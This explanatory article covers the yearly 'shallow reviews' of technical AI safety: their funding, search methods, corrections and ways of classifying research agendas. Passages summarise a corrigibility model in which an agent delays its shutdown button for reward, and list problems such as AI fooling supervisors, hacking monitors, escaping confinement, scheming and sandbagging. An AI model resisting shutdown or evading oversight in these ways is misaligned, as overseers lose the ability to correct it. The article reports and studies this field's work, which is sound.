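# The shallow reviews of technical AI safety by Gavin Leech and co-authors

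## What the reviews are, who makes them and who pays

The shallow reviews of technical AI safety are yearly indexes of who is working on what in the field. Gavin Leech, a researcher and forecaster who posts as "technicalities", started them in November 2023 with a collaborator who goes by Stag. Each edition is a very long post on both LessWrong, a discussion site that hosts much of the argument about AI risk, and the Alignment Forum, its sister site for specialists.

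Each edition lists research agendas under topic headings, with a short entry for each. In the reviews, a research agenda is a line of work whose members share methods, aims or simply leaders and collaborators. It can span several organisations, and one person can belong to several agendas. A typical entry gives a summary, some names, recent papers and posts, published critiques and funders. It also gives a theory of change, meaning the steps by which the work is supposed to make AI safer, and a rough headcount in full-time equivalents, or FTEs (two people on half time make one FTE). For example, the Simplex entry in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) covers a small group that studies what structures a system must track to predict the future. The entry names Paul Riechers and Adam Shai, estimates 1 to 10 FTEs, links two outputs, lists critiques as "not found" and records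 74,000 dollars of publicly announced funding.

The first edition, Gavin Leech and Stag's *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* (2023), opens by arguing that nobody can improve how a field allocates its people and money without knowing how it allocates them now. Leech and Stag thought alignment researchers had almost no common knowledge of this. People did not know what their colleagues were doing and why, or "what is abandoned and why, what is renamed". The review is an index for someone who wonders what became of an exciting idea they once heard at a conference, or who has read a surprising post and wants to find others pursuing the same idea. Leech and Stag cheerfully called it unreadably long, something to search rather than read through. The lists of inactive work serve the same readers. The 2024 edition lists David Krueger's laboratory at Cambridge as inactive and Krueger's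 group at Mila, the Montreal AI institute, as active.

"AI safety" has many meanings, so Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) uses its own definition. It covers technical work "intended to prevent future cognitive systems from having large unintended negative effects". (Arb Research is a consultancy that Leech co-founded.) The word "unintended" excludes deliberate misuse of AI, and the review also leaves out policy, strategy and AI rights, among other neighbouring subjects.

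Others had mapped the field before Leech and Stag. For some years a pseudonymous writer called Larks published an annual literature review and a comparison of the charities behind the research, to help donors decide where to give. In 2022 Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland posted an overview of what everyone in technical alignment was doing and why. By late 2023 the Larks series had ended, and Leech and Stag judged most existing maps too old to be useful guides. They said directing donations was not their main purpose, though they suggested a few places to give.

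The series has given donors less funding information over time. The first edition listed each agenda's resources, often with a dollar figure. The 2024 edition still aimed to show funders what already had money and how much, but added that this "proves to be hard". In 2025 Arb Research stopped collating public funding figures.

Three editions are out:

| Edition | Published | Title | People credited | Links, by the authors' count |
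|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | November 2023 | *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* | Leech and Stag | about 200 |
| 2024 | 29 December 2024 | *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* | Leech's team, with Shoshannah Tekofsky as research manager | about 300 |
| 2025 | 17 December 2025 | *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* | a team at Arb Research; Ozzie Gooen and his organisation QURI built a website for the data | about 800 |

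Arb Research attributed the rise in the last column to a bigger field and a more thorough search, and estimated that the field was growing by around 20% a year. At that rate, 300 links would have become about 360, so most of the jump to 800 must come from the more thorough search.

The authors did not plan a yearly series. Leech wrote in 2023 that the live agendas had changed completely in the five years since he entered the field, and he closed the introduction with "See you in 5 years." The next edition came thirteen months later. Leech's CV now lists an "Annual review of AI safety (2023–Present)".

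### Who has paid

Nobody paid for the first edition. Leech called it pro bono work, then corrected himself, saying that he had tried and failed to get retroactive funding, which is payment for work already done.

Leech sought funding for the second edition in advance, through a 2024 appeal on Manifund, a website where people post projects and the public can fund them. Manifund also gives budgets to "regrantors", people with expertise in the field who pass the money on at their own discretion. For $8,000, donors would get 80 hours of work, at $100 an hour, on a bare update that reused the old categories and left readers to correct mistakes in the comments. For $13,000, the team would put much more effort into checking details and seeking consensus, and would write more commentary. For $17,000, it would also add a section on academic work and other efforts outside the authors' own circle, and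 produce a "glossy formal report" for policy people.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind and one of the regrantors, paid for the cheapest version and posted his reasons under Leech's appeal. He thought newcomers gained more from a list of every area worth considering, with key links, than from an author's opinions about which areas matter most, unless that author had excellent taste. He was not convinced that much had changed since 2023. He expected the cheap version to contain more errors, but expected readers to catch most of them and thought a more expensive version would have errors too. On that view, the extra commentary at the middle funding level was not worth much, though he had no objection to others paying for it.

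A private donor offered to cover the remaining gap, and Leech asked people to stop sending money. Then Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of AI safety work, came across the project through a forum post by Austin Chen of Manifund and added 5,000 dollars. It recorded the grant to Arb Research under capacity building for global catastrophic risks, its heading for work that brings people and knowledge into the field. A donor then gave another 10,000 dollars, which Leech said would partly fund the 2025 edition. The project had raised about 10,000 dollars before Open Philanthropy's grant, so the total was probably around 25,000, well above the top level of the appeal.

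The donors got part of what the appeal described. Leech reported to them in spring 2025 that the post had gone up roughly on time and that all the spending had gone on salaries. The team had searched conference papers for academic work and found some that Leech thought LessWrong underrated, though less than he had hoped. He dropped the glossy version for policy readers after comments from the funders, and put the surplus towards the 2025 review.

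The most demanding promise was to seek sign-off from more than half of the people covered, and there is no public sign that the team got it. Leech did not mention it in his account to donors. The 2024 edition says only that the team asked some reviewers to comment on the draft, and it thanks fourteen people for comments, a small fraction of the researchers named in its entries. Some researchers may have approved their entries privately, but a name in an entry does not show that the person agreed to its wording.

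Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, paid for the 2025 edition. Arb Research acknowledged the funding but didn't state the amount.

Several of the reviews' funders and writers are also involved in the field the reviews cover. Coefficient Giving also funds a good deal of the research that the reviews list. Under its old name, it appears as a funder in many entries of the 2024 edition, including one for a programme that granted 18 million dollars that year. Nanda paid for the same edition and appears in it among the leading names in interpretability. Leech has since become a regrantor, with money to give to the field he reviews. Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, a public ledger of these grants, shows that in December 2025 he gave 25,000 dollars to PIBBSS, a research programme he had praised in his 2023 commentary for bringing new kinds of people into the field.

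All of this is public. The only change that funders are known to have prompted was dropping the glossy report. The format gives donors little to influence, since the entries mostly list and link and do not score anybody. Favouritism could more easily affect which critiques an entry links to, or how generously it describes an agenda's theory of change, though nobody seems to have shown that it has.

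### The 2026 edition

In a comment on Manifund, Leech announced that he was "fully funding" a fourth edition from his regranting budget. The comment dates from 2026, since he wrote that Arb ran experiments for the 2025 edition "last year". The ledger of grants runs to June 2026 and lists no payment to the review, so he probably made the grant after that. He did not state the sum, and described the team only as "Stephen and the crew", who he said had done most of the work on past editions. In the 2024 appeal, Leech also listed Stephen on the team and credited him with much of the little statistical description that the field had.

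This is the most direct conflict of interest in the series, because Leech founded the reviews and now funds them. He declared the conflict in the same comment and said that neither he nor Arb would take any of the money. That addresses personal gain, but he is still not a disinterested judge of whether the review deserves another year. In 2024 Nanda doubted whether enough had changed to justify a thorough update, and an outside funder might have raised that doubt again.

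Leech answered that plenty had changed, naming "the return of theory, voluntary alignment, legal alignment, meta-models". He called the review an important resource for people entering the field or trying to make sense of it. He also addressed the objection that anyone can now have an AI system build such an index. Arb had tried letting AI devise the categories in 2025, and he found the result "extremely lacklustre". He thought the test worth repeating but predicted that people would again have to do much of the rethinking by hand. He based that prediction on the models of 2025, which have improved a great deal since, so the new edition will test it better than the old experiment did. Leech welcomed the other maps of the field that are starting to appear, including the forthcoming "1000 Years of AI Safety", but did not regard them as replacements.

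No 2026 edition appears to have come out by 5 December 2026, which is consistent with the timing of the last two editions, published on 29 and 17 December. When a reader of the 2025 post offered to help with future presentation, one of the team replied that they were thinking of making the review "real-time rather than annual" and would talk once they had recovered.

### Who uses the reviews

Much of the evidence that people use the reviews comes from their authors, including a 2024 appeal in which Leech was asking for money. He wrote that the first edition had earned 100 karma (readers' votes) on the Alignment Forum, a score he called very rare, and that it was a standard introductory resource at 80,000 Hours, the careers advice organisation. He also quoted Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, as saying that the post did a pretty good job and that "posts like this should come out every few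 months". He called the second edition "fairly well-received", with less karma than the first.

The funders' praise is a little more independent, though people who have just decided to pay for something tend to speak well of it. Nanda wrote that Leech had convinced him the first post still drew enough traffic to be worth updating, which suggests that Nanda had asked about this. Matt Putz of Open Philanthropy called the overview a valuable reference, especially for newcomers.

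Better evidence comes from readers with no stake in the project. One commenter on the 2024 edition had pointed several people to its predecessor. Three comments in a July 2025 question-and-answer thread with career advisers on the Effective Altruism Forum link to the 2024 edition, as does a reply to a May 2025 request for AI safety career advice. A reader commented on the 2025 post that the review helps them understand the layout of the field a bit better every year, and two instalments of a self-study journal from February 2026 link to it.

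Nearly all of these people are learning the field or advising those who are. That fits what Nanda thought he was paying for. The appeal had also promised to help funders see what already had money, but there is little evidence that they used the review this way. The funders who praised it recommended it to newcomers, and none described a grant it had helped them decide.

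## How the material is gathered, written up and corrected

### From word of mouth to systematic search

The first edition included work if Gavin Leech had heard of it and at least one person had been doing it recently. Leech said the list was probably a couple of months behind because he doesn't go to parties. He and Stag wrote the entries from public documents and, where they could, from private correspondence. They did not search for relevant work by academics and ordinary laboratories who don't call it alignment. Nobody, including the two of them, had read all of the material. Leech expected the post to contain more than ten inaccurate claims and encouraged readers to complain about them.

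In 2024 the team started from the old list and searched for missing work. They automatically downloaded papers from machine-learning conferences and from arXiv, the site where most AI researchers post their papers. They also downloaded every Alignment Forum post and reviewed the top 100 by karma and novelty. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* gives its inclusion criterion as "vibes", meaning whether the work seemed relevant to the team. From this edition on, the team used only public information, and they warned that this would make their entries inaccurate by some unknown amount.

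The 2025 search was much more systematic. Arb Research covered the year to 30 November 2025, with a few exceptions, and collected every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract. ("Steerability" is a rival term that some academics use.) To these the team added:

- all the papers of about 120 safety researchers
- all Alignment Forum posts, and all LessWrong posts under the heading "AI"
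- link collections by four people who follow the field
- a year of Twitter, read ad hoc, and several conference and workshop pages

The team collected around 300 links by hand before switching to software they built to crawl the sources, which eventually gathered some 3,300 candidate links. A language model then extracted details such as titles, discarded links that looked irrelevant and provisionally assigned the rest to agendas. According to *Methodology*, a page on the review's website, this step had "systematic omissions". The team therefore set the filter conservatively, then manually checked and reclassified every link that passed. They also added many links by hand, but a paper that the filter wrongly rejected could get in only if someone on the team knew of it or came across it elsewhere.

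The team members then divided about 70 agendas among themselves, splitting and merging some as they wrote. Ten friends in AI safety reviewed the draft of about 80 pages. After editing it, the team asked 50 technical researchers to look quickly at the parts they knew best. It is unclear how many of them replied. The acknowledgements name 34 people "and others", compared with 26 in 2023 and 14 in 2024.

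The introduction and the list of changes give the number of links kept as about 800, while the methods section gives about 700, out of "2000+" in the raw scrape. The review doesn't explain the difference. Links added by hand after the scrape may account for some of it, and repeats for some more, since a paper can appear under several agendas or even twice under one. The entry on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) has 57 outputs, two of which are listed twice (Anthropic's study of "agentic misalignment" and its auditing tool Petri). Depending on which figures one takes, between a fifth and a third of the candidates were included.

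The team searched for critiques separately, checking LessWrong posts that linked to a piece of work, papers that cited it on Google Scholar, and results from a commercial link-tracking tool. They found technical critiques "somewhat rare" and thought their own coverage was probably very poor, so an entry without critiques is weak evidence that an agenda has no critics.

### What "shallow" means in hours

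The authors call the reviews shallow because they are not specialists in most of what they cover and because they spent only about an hour on each entry in 2024 and about two in 2025. At two hours each, 70 agendas would take 140 hours, presumably not counting the gathering and checking.

A commenter on the 2023 edition had written up an opinionated view of somebody else's alignment agenda three times, and said each one took something like 100 hours. That was just the time needed to state the disagreement clearly, "forget about resolving our differences". At that rate, covering 70 agendas in the same depth would take one person nearly four years of full-time work.

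The remark came in a discussion of a different kind of survey. Another commenter had proposed picking one point of view and describing every agenda by the assumptions it needs, so that researchers could see where they really disagree. Writing such a survey would require understanding every agenda deeply, and the result would never be neutral. Someone else replied that deep and shallow reviews serve very different purposes and that having one shouldn't stop anybody from writing the other.

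### The argument over Holtman's paper

Another exchange under the 2023 edition illustrates what an hour or two can and can't establish. The edition's section on corrigibility pointed readers to "Holtman's neglected result", Koen Holtman's paper *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*. A corrigible AI system lets people correct it, and the usual test case is an off button. An agent rewarded for working earns less if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. If its designers reward it for shutting down, it may prefer to press the button itself. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues wrote that a solution would need an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, neither prevents nor causes the press, and keeps the shutdown mechanism working.

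One reader asked for a summary of Holtman's 35-page paper, and another spent "a good hour or two" on it and posted a reconstruction. In the paper's simplified world, an agent starts six steps away from a human pressing the button. Ordinary work earns it 10 a step. It can instead earn 8 and move the press 0.6 of a step later or earlier. Without any correction, the best policy is to work once, delay twelve times, work once more and then shut down, which gives the agent fourteen steps instead of six.

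The remedy is to pay the agent once, when the button is pressed, the difference between what it could expect to earn if nobody ever pressed the button and what it can expect now. The agent then does equally well whether the press comes early or late, so it has no reason to give up 2 per step to change the timing.

The commenter thought Soares and colleagues had already considered this solution and found its weakness, which is that an agent indifferent to the button has no reason to keep it working. The commenter thought a later part of the paper tried to fix this by giving the agent extra reward for shutting down after the press, but objected that the one-off reward stayed the same when it should have fallen to offset the extra. Being switched off would then be worth more than carrying on, and an agent that could bring the press forward far enough would do so. The commenter concluded, "based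 on a quick skim", that the paper does not solve corrigibility.

Holtman replied in the thread, accepting parts of the summary but disputing this reading. He wrote that the extra reward was meant to make the agent look after its actuators, the parts it needs for any physical action during shutdown. He had added this further requirement himself. He protected the button itself through the design of its physical surroundings. He also denied that the extra reward gave the agent any reason to press the button, arguing that if it had, the paper's simulation would have shown the agent pressing it and the proof would have failed.

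The two disagree about whether the payment still balances once the agent earns something extra for shutting down, and nobody in the thread seems to have checked the proof. The simulation is weaker evidence than Holtman suggested, because the objection concerns large steps and the paper's default step is only 0.6. A proof that covers steps of any size would answer the objection. Holtman also said that the answer depends on the meaning of "corrigibility" and "solved", and that he might agree that some kinds remain unsolved.

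The commenter spent about as long reading the paper as a whole entry gets in the 2025 edition, and reached a verdict that the paper's author rejects. Readers can't learn this from the words "neglected result", which also don't point them to the two later papers in which, Holtman said, he had presented the same results with more accessible mathematics.

### Errors and what became of them

The authors ask for corrections in every edition and usually act on them. They have fixed a misspelt name, a broken link and a mislabelled agenda in response to comments. In 2023 Zach Stein-Perlman helped them add a missing entry on surrounding an untrusted AI model with filters and monitors, an approach that now falls under the term "AI control". In 2024 a reader called Satron asked them to remove Adam Gleave's critique of "guaranteed safe AI", which aims at provable guarantees about an AI system's behaviour,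 saying the critique gave no concrete reasons. They kept it but recorded the objection in a footnote.

Some of the errors concerned money and headcounts. A member of one mathematical research programme wrote that it had about two full-time staff and another major contributor, not the three to six given in the 2023 entry. A researcher objected that the same edition listed them as receiving $68,000 from Lightspeed Grants, which had rejected their application. Stag had found the grant on a public list of recommendations. One commenter had heard that another fund, whose software Lightspeed used, had published the list too early. Lightspeed soon told the researcher that they would receive a grant after all, because its donor Jaan Tallinn had increased his contribution.

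Another error passed from one edition to the next. In 2023 Leech and Stag listed a comment by Nate Soares as a critique of an agenda called the Open Agency Architecture. A reader pointed out that Soares was only summarising the idea and had written that he was "simply attempting to regurgitate" it. The 2024 edition listed the same comment as a critique of guaranteed safe AI, and the reader posted the correction again. The second correction has no reply from the team under it. The team seems to have reused the old list without rechecking the link, since anyone who read the comment would probably have noticed the mistake.

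The most serious complaint concerns the 2025 entry for AE Studio, a company that looks for promising but overlooked alignment ideas. A commenter from the company wrote that the entry listed three outputs with correct links but invented titles, such as "Learning Representations of Alignment". The only critique in the entry, "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage", did not exist, and its web address contained the placeholder "example-critique". The commenter thought a language model had made these up and did not know how many other entries had the same problem.

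No reply to the complaint appears in the thread, but the team corrected the entry. The post now lists the three real papers that the commenter supplied, and the space where the critique was is blank. By February 2026, the entry's page, *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, on the review's website also listed those papers.

Under the same post, a reader asked how much AI had helped with the writing. Co-author Tomáš Gavenčiak replied for the Arb Research team that the review "was written entirely by us" and linked to an account of how they had used language models. According to the methods section, they gave the models one simple task at a time and watched the results closely. The tasks included extracting details from links, sorting them and, later, final formatting.

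The AE Studio entry is hard to reconcile with this. A model extracting titles might get one wrong, but it couldn't have extracted a critique that didn't exist. Most likely a model generated text for the entry and nobody replaced it before publication. The team missed the mistake, as did any of the ten friends and 50 specialists who saw that part. One bad entry doesn't show that models wrote the others, and a reader who followed the three links would still have reached real papers. But Gavenčiak's "entirely" looks too strong. The team has published its data and code, so an outsider could compare every title with the page it links to, but nobody seems to have published such a check.

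### The charge of a LessWrong bias

A commenter on the 2023 edition accused it of "reinforcing the bubble" by picking projects familiar to LessWrong readers. The critic was probably Roman Leventov, since another comment in the thread proposes a classification of AI safety work much like one Leventov had published. The critic pointed out that the review's section on cooperation covered only a handful of projects, although many academics in many countries study cooperation, game theory and governance. The review also left out efforts to make society stable enough to cope with the arrival of superintelligent AI, and 16 projects that the US National Science Foundation was funding under its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, with grants of $250,000 to $800,000 each.

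Leech added a line about one of the suggested agendas and rejected most of the rest. He said he had left out work on society at large because the post was "already unmanageable" without policy, political economy and ideology, and that he had nothing against the people doing it. He called the accusation that the site was biased against such work "perfectly true last year, but no longer". Sharon Li was the only one of the NSF researchers who seemed to him to be doing anything relevant to artificial general intelligence (AGI), though he was happy to be corrected.

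The critic replied that the suggestion was about the science of governance and contracts, which is technical, and that Leech had mistaken it for ordinary policy work. The critic added that Leech's sharp distinction between AGI safety and the safety of present systems was controversial, and that most of the NSF projects looked potentially relevant from their abstracts. Open Philanthropy was also a partner in the programme and its staff helped assess the applications, so the critic thought they were unlikely to have chosen many irrelevant projects.

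A year later, the 2024 edition gave the programme its own entry, which described its theory of change as applying safety engineering from other fields to AI. The programme was now included, as the critic had wanted, but Leech seems to have changed his mind less about its relevance. The entry names only two people, Dan Hendrycks and the same Sharon Li, and lists two outputs, although the programme had 18 million dollars of grants that year.

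The wider searches of 2024 and 2025 also partly answered the charge, but they have their own bias. They favour people who use the phrase "AI safety" or who are on a list of 120 people the authors already regard as safety researchers. Another commenter had argued in 2023 that most of the alignment work that will eventually matter is done under other names, such as control theory or differential geometry, and that the field will absorb it once somebody sees the connection. None of the searches would reliably find such work. The search for critiques also relied on LessWrong, since links between its posts were one of the main ways of finding them. Arb Research itself said that the review mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", the kind on which one can already write a paper.

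### Requests for a living document

Since the first edition, readers have asked for something they could update themselves. One proposed a community wiki where researchers would describe their own work in words they endorsed, but acknowledged that it would be hard to agree on who could add what. Another suggested a shared document for each agenda, owned by a researcher in that area, and a maintainer to remind people to update them. Others pointed out that LessWrong already had a wiki and that a website called AI-Plans was already collecting agendas and criticisms of them. In 2024 a reader asked for a public GitHub repository where people could submit changes to their own entries and everyone could see the history.

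Letting researchers write their own entries would have prevented some of the mistakes above, such as the errors in AE Studio's paper titles and the mathematical programme's staff count. But researchers would also want their entries to make them look good, especially if funders or newcomers used the review. One commenter on the first edition expected its clarity to be rare for that reason. Keeping such a review up to date also takes a lot of work.

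The 2025 team put its data and processing code on GitHub, which meets part of the 2024 request. It has not said who would write or approve updates if the review became real-time. The team expects that the field will eventually be too big for anyone to compile such a detailed list by hand, even with the help of language models.

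## How the reviews sort and describe research agendas

### The categories

Once the authors have gathered the material, they have to decide which pieces of work belong together. Every edition arranges the agendas as a tree, with broad categories at the top and narrower headings beneath them. The categories of the three editions correspond roughly as follows:

| Kind of work | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
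|---|---|---|---|
| Testing what models can do and how they behave | Understand existing models | Understand existing models | Evals |
| Studying what goes on inside models | Understand existing models | Understand existing models | White-box safety |
| Shaping or restraining what models do | Control the thing | Control the thing | Black-box safety, mostly |
| Designing systems so that safety follows from how they are built | (under Theory) | Safety by design | Safety by construction |
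| Using AI to supervise or align AI | Make AI solve it | Make AI solve it | Make AI solve it |
| Mathematical and philosophical groundwork | Theory | Theory | Theory |
| Studying how many AIs and people interact | (under Theory) | (under Theory) | Multi-agent first |
| Organisations that pursue several lines at once | Labs with miscellaneous efforts | Miscellaneous | Labs (giant companies only) |

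In the 2024 review, "safety by design" meant avoiding deep learning, the technique behind nearly all current AI. The category had one entry, for Conjecture, a company that wants to build AI from small steps modelled on human reasoning. The 2025 review replaced it with "safety by construction", which covers any approach that tries to give assurances about a system's outputs and can still scale. Guaranteed safe AI has been in a different category each year, first theory, then control, then safety by construction. All three choices are defensible because it aims to restrain AI systems by mathematical proof.

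The biggest change in 2025 was replacing the division between understanding and control with one between black-box and white-box work. Black-box researchers work with a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box researchers look at its internal workings. Arb Research said only that it wanted to accommodate shifts in the field. A likely reason, suggested by a footnote in the 2024 edition, is that much interpretability research aims to change models as well as understand them. Activation engineering, for instance, steers what a model writes by altering its internal signals as it runs. Leech and Stag listed it under both understanding and control in 2023, but the 2025 edition lists it only under white-box work.

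Some entries don't fit the new division neatly either. Unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge or abilities from a trained model, is under black-box safety, although some of the papers in its entry are listed as "mostly white-box". Another black-box entry covers steering a model through its internal representations, which is very close to activation engineering.

Arb Research also described the 2025 agendas as "less charisma-based and more about solution type". In 2024, several entries had the name of a group or its leaders in the title, such as "Anthropic: Bowman/Perez" and "ARC Theory: Formalizing heuristic arguments". In 2025, the ARC entry became "Heuristic explanations", and Simplex became one of several names under "Representation structure and geometry". Sorting by type of solution helps newcomers who know what kind of problem they like but not who works on it. But the entry on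 brain-like AGI still names only Steve Byrnes, and the one on "tiling agents" (systems that keep their goals when they modify themselves) names only Abram Demski.

The large AI companies now have their own category, which covers their corporate structure, safety teams and risk frameworks. A table compares five of them. By its estimates, safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at each company, and the companies' average scores from three outside raters range from 17% to 51%.

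Evals, or tests of what a model can do or tends to do, became a top-level category because there were so many of them. The 2024 edition had called them "arguably not itself safety work but a useful input". *Evals* (2025), a page on the review's website, lists 183 papers under 12 agendas, nearly a quarter of the 2025 edition's links. Red-teaming and general capability tests account for half of the papers.

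### What an entry contains

Each entry's core fields have stayed the same across editions, but the listed outputs have become much easier to use. The 2023 edition often listed them as links with cryptic labels like "quantum??", while the 2025 edition usually gives full titles and authors.

Leech and his co-authors sometimes supply an agenda's theory of change themselves. They could find no stated plan for the training that AI companies use to make models helpful and inoffensive, so they "imputed" one. It lists what would have to be true for the work to succeed: progress is smooth, deception doesn't come easily to models, and training for what people want also prevents what they don't want. Such a list is useful to a sceptic, but a researcher at one of those companies might not accept it.

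The reviews name people to help orient readers. When someone pointed out that the 2023 entry for a New York University group left out its students and postdocs, a commenter who was apparently one of the authors replied that being named "isn't meant as an honorific".

FTE estimates are too rough to add up or compare across years. The authors put the company training work at about 1,000 people in 2023, "1000+" in 2024 and more than 500 "in some sense" in 2025, though the companies surely did not halve their teams while the field was growing. In 2025 the entries for "pragmatic interpretability" and "other interpretability" have the same ten names and the same estimate of 30 to 60, so adding them would probably count the same people twice.

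The 2023 entries also had a line for five criteria from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk. They concern how fit an organisation is to handle dangerous AI: trustworthy command, closure (keeping its research to itself), operational security, commitment to the common good, and an "alignment mindset". Wherever the line appeared, the answer was a question mark. Leech called this "Chekhov's evaluation" and said he meant it to remind readers how little people in the field know about each other, not to criticise anybody.

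The joke was confusing because Leech and Stag also used question marks for ordinary gaps, such as an unknown headcount or budget. A reader who had skipped the introduction could not tell a deliberate blank from missing information. The criteria also make more sense for a company building powerful AI than for one person proving theorems. The 2024 review dropped the criteria "because we made our point last year and it's clutter".

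### Orthodox problems and Ngo's grid

In their place, the 2024 edition introduced two ways of classifying agendas that cut across the tree. One uses a list of 13 core problems that David Dalrymple, a researcher known online as davidad, published in August 2023. The authors tag each agenda with their best guess at which problems it would help with if it succeeded. *Orthodox Problems* (2025), another page on the review's website, counts the agendas for each:

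| Problem, in plain words | Agendas in 2025 |
|---|---|
| 1. Human values are complex, and small errors in specifying them could be disastrous | 24 |
| 2. An AI with almost any goal has reason to resist shutdown or modification, so corrigibility is hard to maintain | 6 |
| 3. Preventing a catastrophe may itself take dangerous AI capabilities | 1 |
| 4. Goals learned in training may carry over wrongly to new situations | 29 |
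| 5. Advanced AIs will tend to seek resources and self-preservation whatever their final goals | 8 |
| 6. Plans good enough to work may be too complex for people to check | 0 |
| 7. A superintelligence could fool its human supervisors | 26 |
| 8. A superintelligence could hack the software that monitors it | 13 |
| 9. People may be too far behind a superintelligence to negotiate with it over values | 3 |
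| 10. An AI with a humanlike mind or goals is not necessarily safe | 3 |
| 11. Somebody else may deploy an unsafe superintelligence first | 3 |
| 12. A confined AI might escape | 8 |
| 13. The transition to advanced AI should be fair and should not concentrate power | 4 |

The table counts agendas, which vary greatly in size, so it is a poor measure of how much attention each problem gets. Corrigibility has a quarter as many agendas as fragile values, and it is probably even further behind in people. Its six agendas are all in the theory and multi-agent categories, and the five with headcounts total between 13 and 45 people. The single agenda on safeguards (filters and monitors placed around a model) has more than 100.

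The counts also depend on how finely the authors divide the work. In 2024, one entry covered nearly all evals, and its tag was "none; a barometer for risk". In 2025, the authors split that entry up and tagged five of the new agendas with problem 7: deception, scheming, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), steganography (hidden messages) and self-awareness. Those five make up almost a fifth of the 26 agendas under problem 7, and much of the increase came from splitting up the evals entry. Problem 6 has no agendas because the authors consider it largely outside the scope of the review. They said much the same of problems 3, 11 and 13.

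A missing tag is also weak evidence that an agenda doesn't address a problem. AI control had a tag for problem 12, which concerns escape, in 2024 but has no problem tags in the 2025 post, although nothing about the approach had changed to make escape less relevant.

The choice of list also matters. Dalrymple wrote it to explain how he hoped to solve these problems, and his own agenda, guaranteed safe AI, gets five tags in 2025, more than most. Leech and his co-authors call the list "noncanonical", and in 2024 they noted that the companies' training work "implicitly questions this framing". A researcher on collective intelligence accepted tags for problems 11 and 13 but said they lost some nuance, because the work is also about futures in which very good and very bad things happen together.

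The other classification adapts a three-by-three grid by Richard Ngo, a researcher formerly at OpenAI. One side of the grid is the target case, meaning how hard an agenda assumes alignment to be:

- **Optimistic**, which Ngo called average: models' written reasoning is faithful, and they do not readily learn to deceive.
- **Worst case**: models commonly seek power, hide messages in ordinary text and may even manipulate their own training.
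- **Pessimistic**: somewhere between the two.

The rows sort agendas by approach. Engineering means repeatedly adjusting a model's outputs, behavioural work studies how outputs depend on inputs, and cognitive work studies the algorithms inside. Leech and co-authors added a fourth row, maths/philosophy, for work that supplies concepts to the other three. The 2024 review classed the companies' training work as engineering for the optimistic case, and mathematical work on whether powerful agents would seek power or accept shutdown as maths/philosophy for the worst case. It classed sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a model's internal activity into interpretable pieces, as cognitive work for the pessimistic case.

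The grid helps a reader see why two sensible researchers might dismiss each other's work, since one may be preparing for a world the other thinks unlikely. But the tags sometimes change. Between 2024 and 2025, the tag for red-teaming went from pessimistic to average, and the tag for developmental interpretability, which studies how structures form during training, went from pessimistic to worst case. The entries do not explain either change. Researchers have also corrected their own tags. For example, Alex Altair said his mathematical work on agents was "definitely not worst-case", and the authors changed its tag to pessimistic.

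Many entries in the 2025 post lack these two tags, but the website fills some of the gaps. Its entry *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025), on using weaker models to supervise stronger ones, is tagged "engineering" and "average case", and *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) is tagged "cognitive". The website is therefore the better source for comparing agendas by these tags.

### One agenda through three editions

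Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda appears in all three editions. Kosoy wants a mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and AI, defines what it means for one agent to be aligned with another, and yields requirements for training an aligned system. In *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, Petillo motivates such work by noting that everyone can discuss everyday questions about what it means to have "goals", but that these questions are too imprecise to answer. Much of the group's research develops infra-Bayesianism, an extension of probability theory for agents that cannot represent every way the world might be.

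| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in the tree | Theory, under "galaxy-brained end-to-end solutions" | Theory | Theory, under "ontology identification" |
| Names | Kosoy | Kosoy, Diffractor | Kosoy, Diffractor, Gergely Szücs |
| FTEs | 2, after correction | 3 | 3 |
| Funders | MIRI, MATS, Effective Ventures, Lightspeed | EA Funds, Survival and Flourishing Fund, ARIA | Survival and Flourishing Fund, ARIA, UK AISI, Coefficient Giving |
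| Amount | unknown | $123,000 | not collected |
| Orthodox problems | not yet in use | 1 and 9 | 1, 4 and 9 |
| Target case and approach | not yet in use | worst case, cognitive | not in the post |
| Outputs | 3 | 4, plus lectures | 6, by the entry's own count |
| Critique | Matolcsi | Matolcsi | Matolcsi |

Leech and Stag had listed this mathematical programme as having three to six staff. Kosoy corrected them in the comments and named two missing funders, Effective Ventures and Lightspeed, which they added. Another commenter was delighted that people were finally writing good summaries of the agenda.

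The entry tells a newcomer what the agenda is about, whom to contact, that it is tiny and where to find a substantial criticism. The finer details need more care. The 2024 edition lists ARIA, a British government research agency, as a funder, but according to a footnote its support was indirect, because it pays Kosoy for work on guaranteed safe AI. One of the 2025 outputs is a LessWrong topic page, so the rise from three outputs to six does not mean that the group doubled its research. The agenda is almost pure mathematics, but the 2024 edition tagged it "cognitive", even though that edition introduced the maths/philosophy row.

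The theory of change is the weakest part. In 2024 and 2025 it is a single line about fixing formal epistemology (the mathematics of belief and evidence) to avoid "deep training problems". It leaves out how better mathematics would reach the companies that train models and which training problems it would prevent. Someone deciding whether to join would have to get that from Kosoy's writing.

### Disputes over names and structure

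One commenter on the 2023 edition thought it misused two of the field's standard terms. The commenter wrote that "scalable oversight" is the problem of giving a good training signal to models so capable that people struggle to judge their work. Leech and Stag had described it as helping humans supervise models and called it hard to separate from ambitious interpretability. The commenter objected that interpretability is a different activity, and wanted to move scalable oversight from the "make AI solve it" category to "control the thing".

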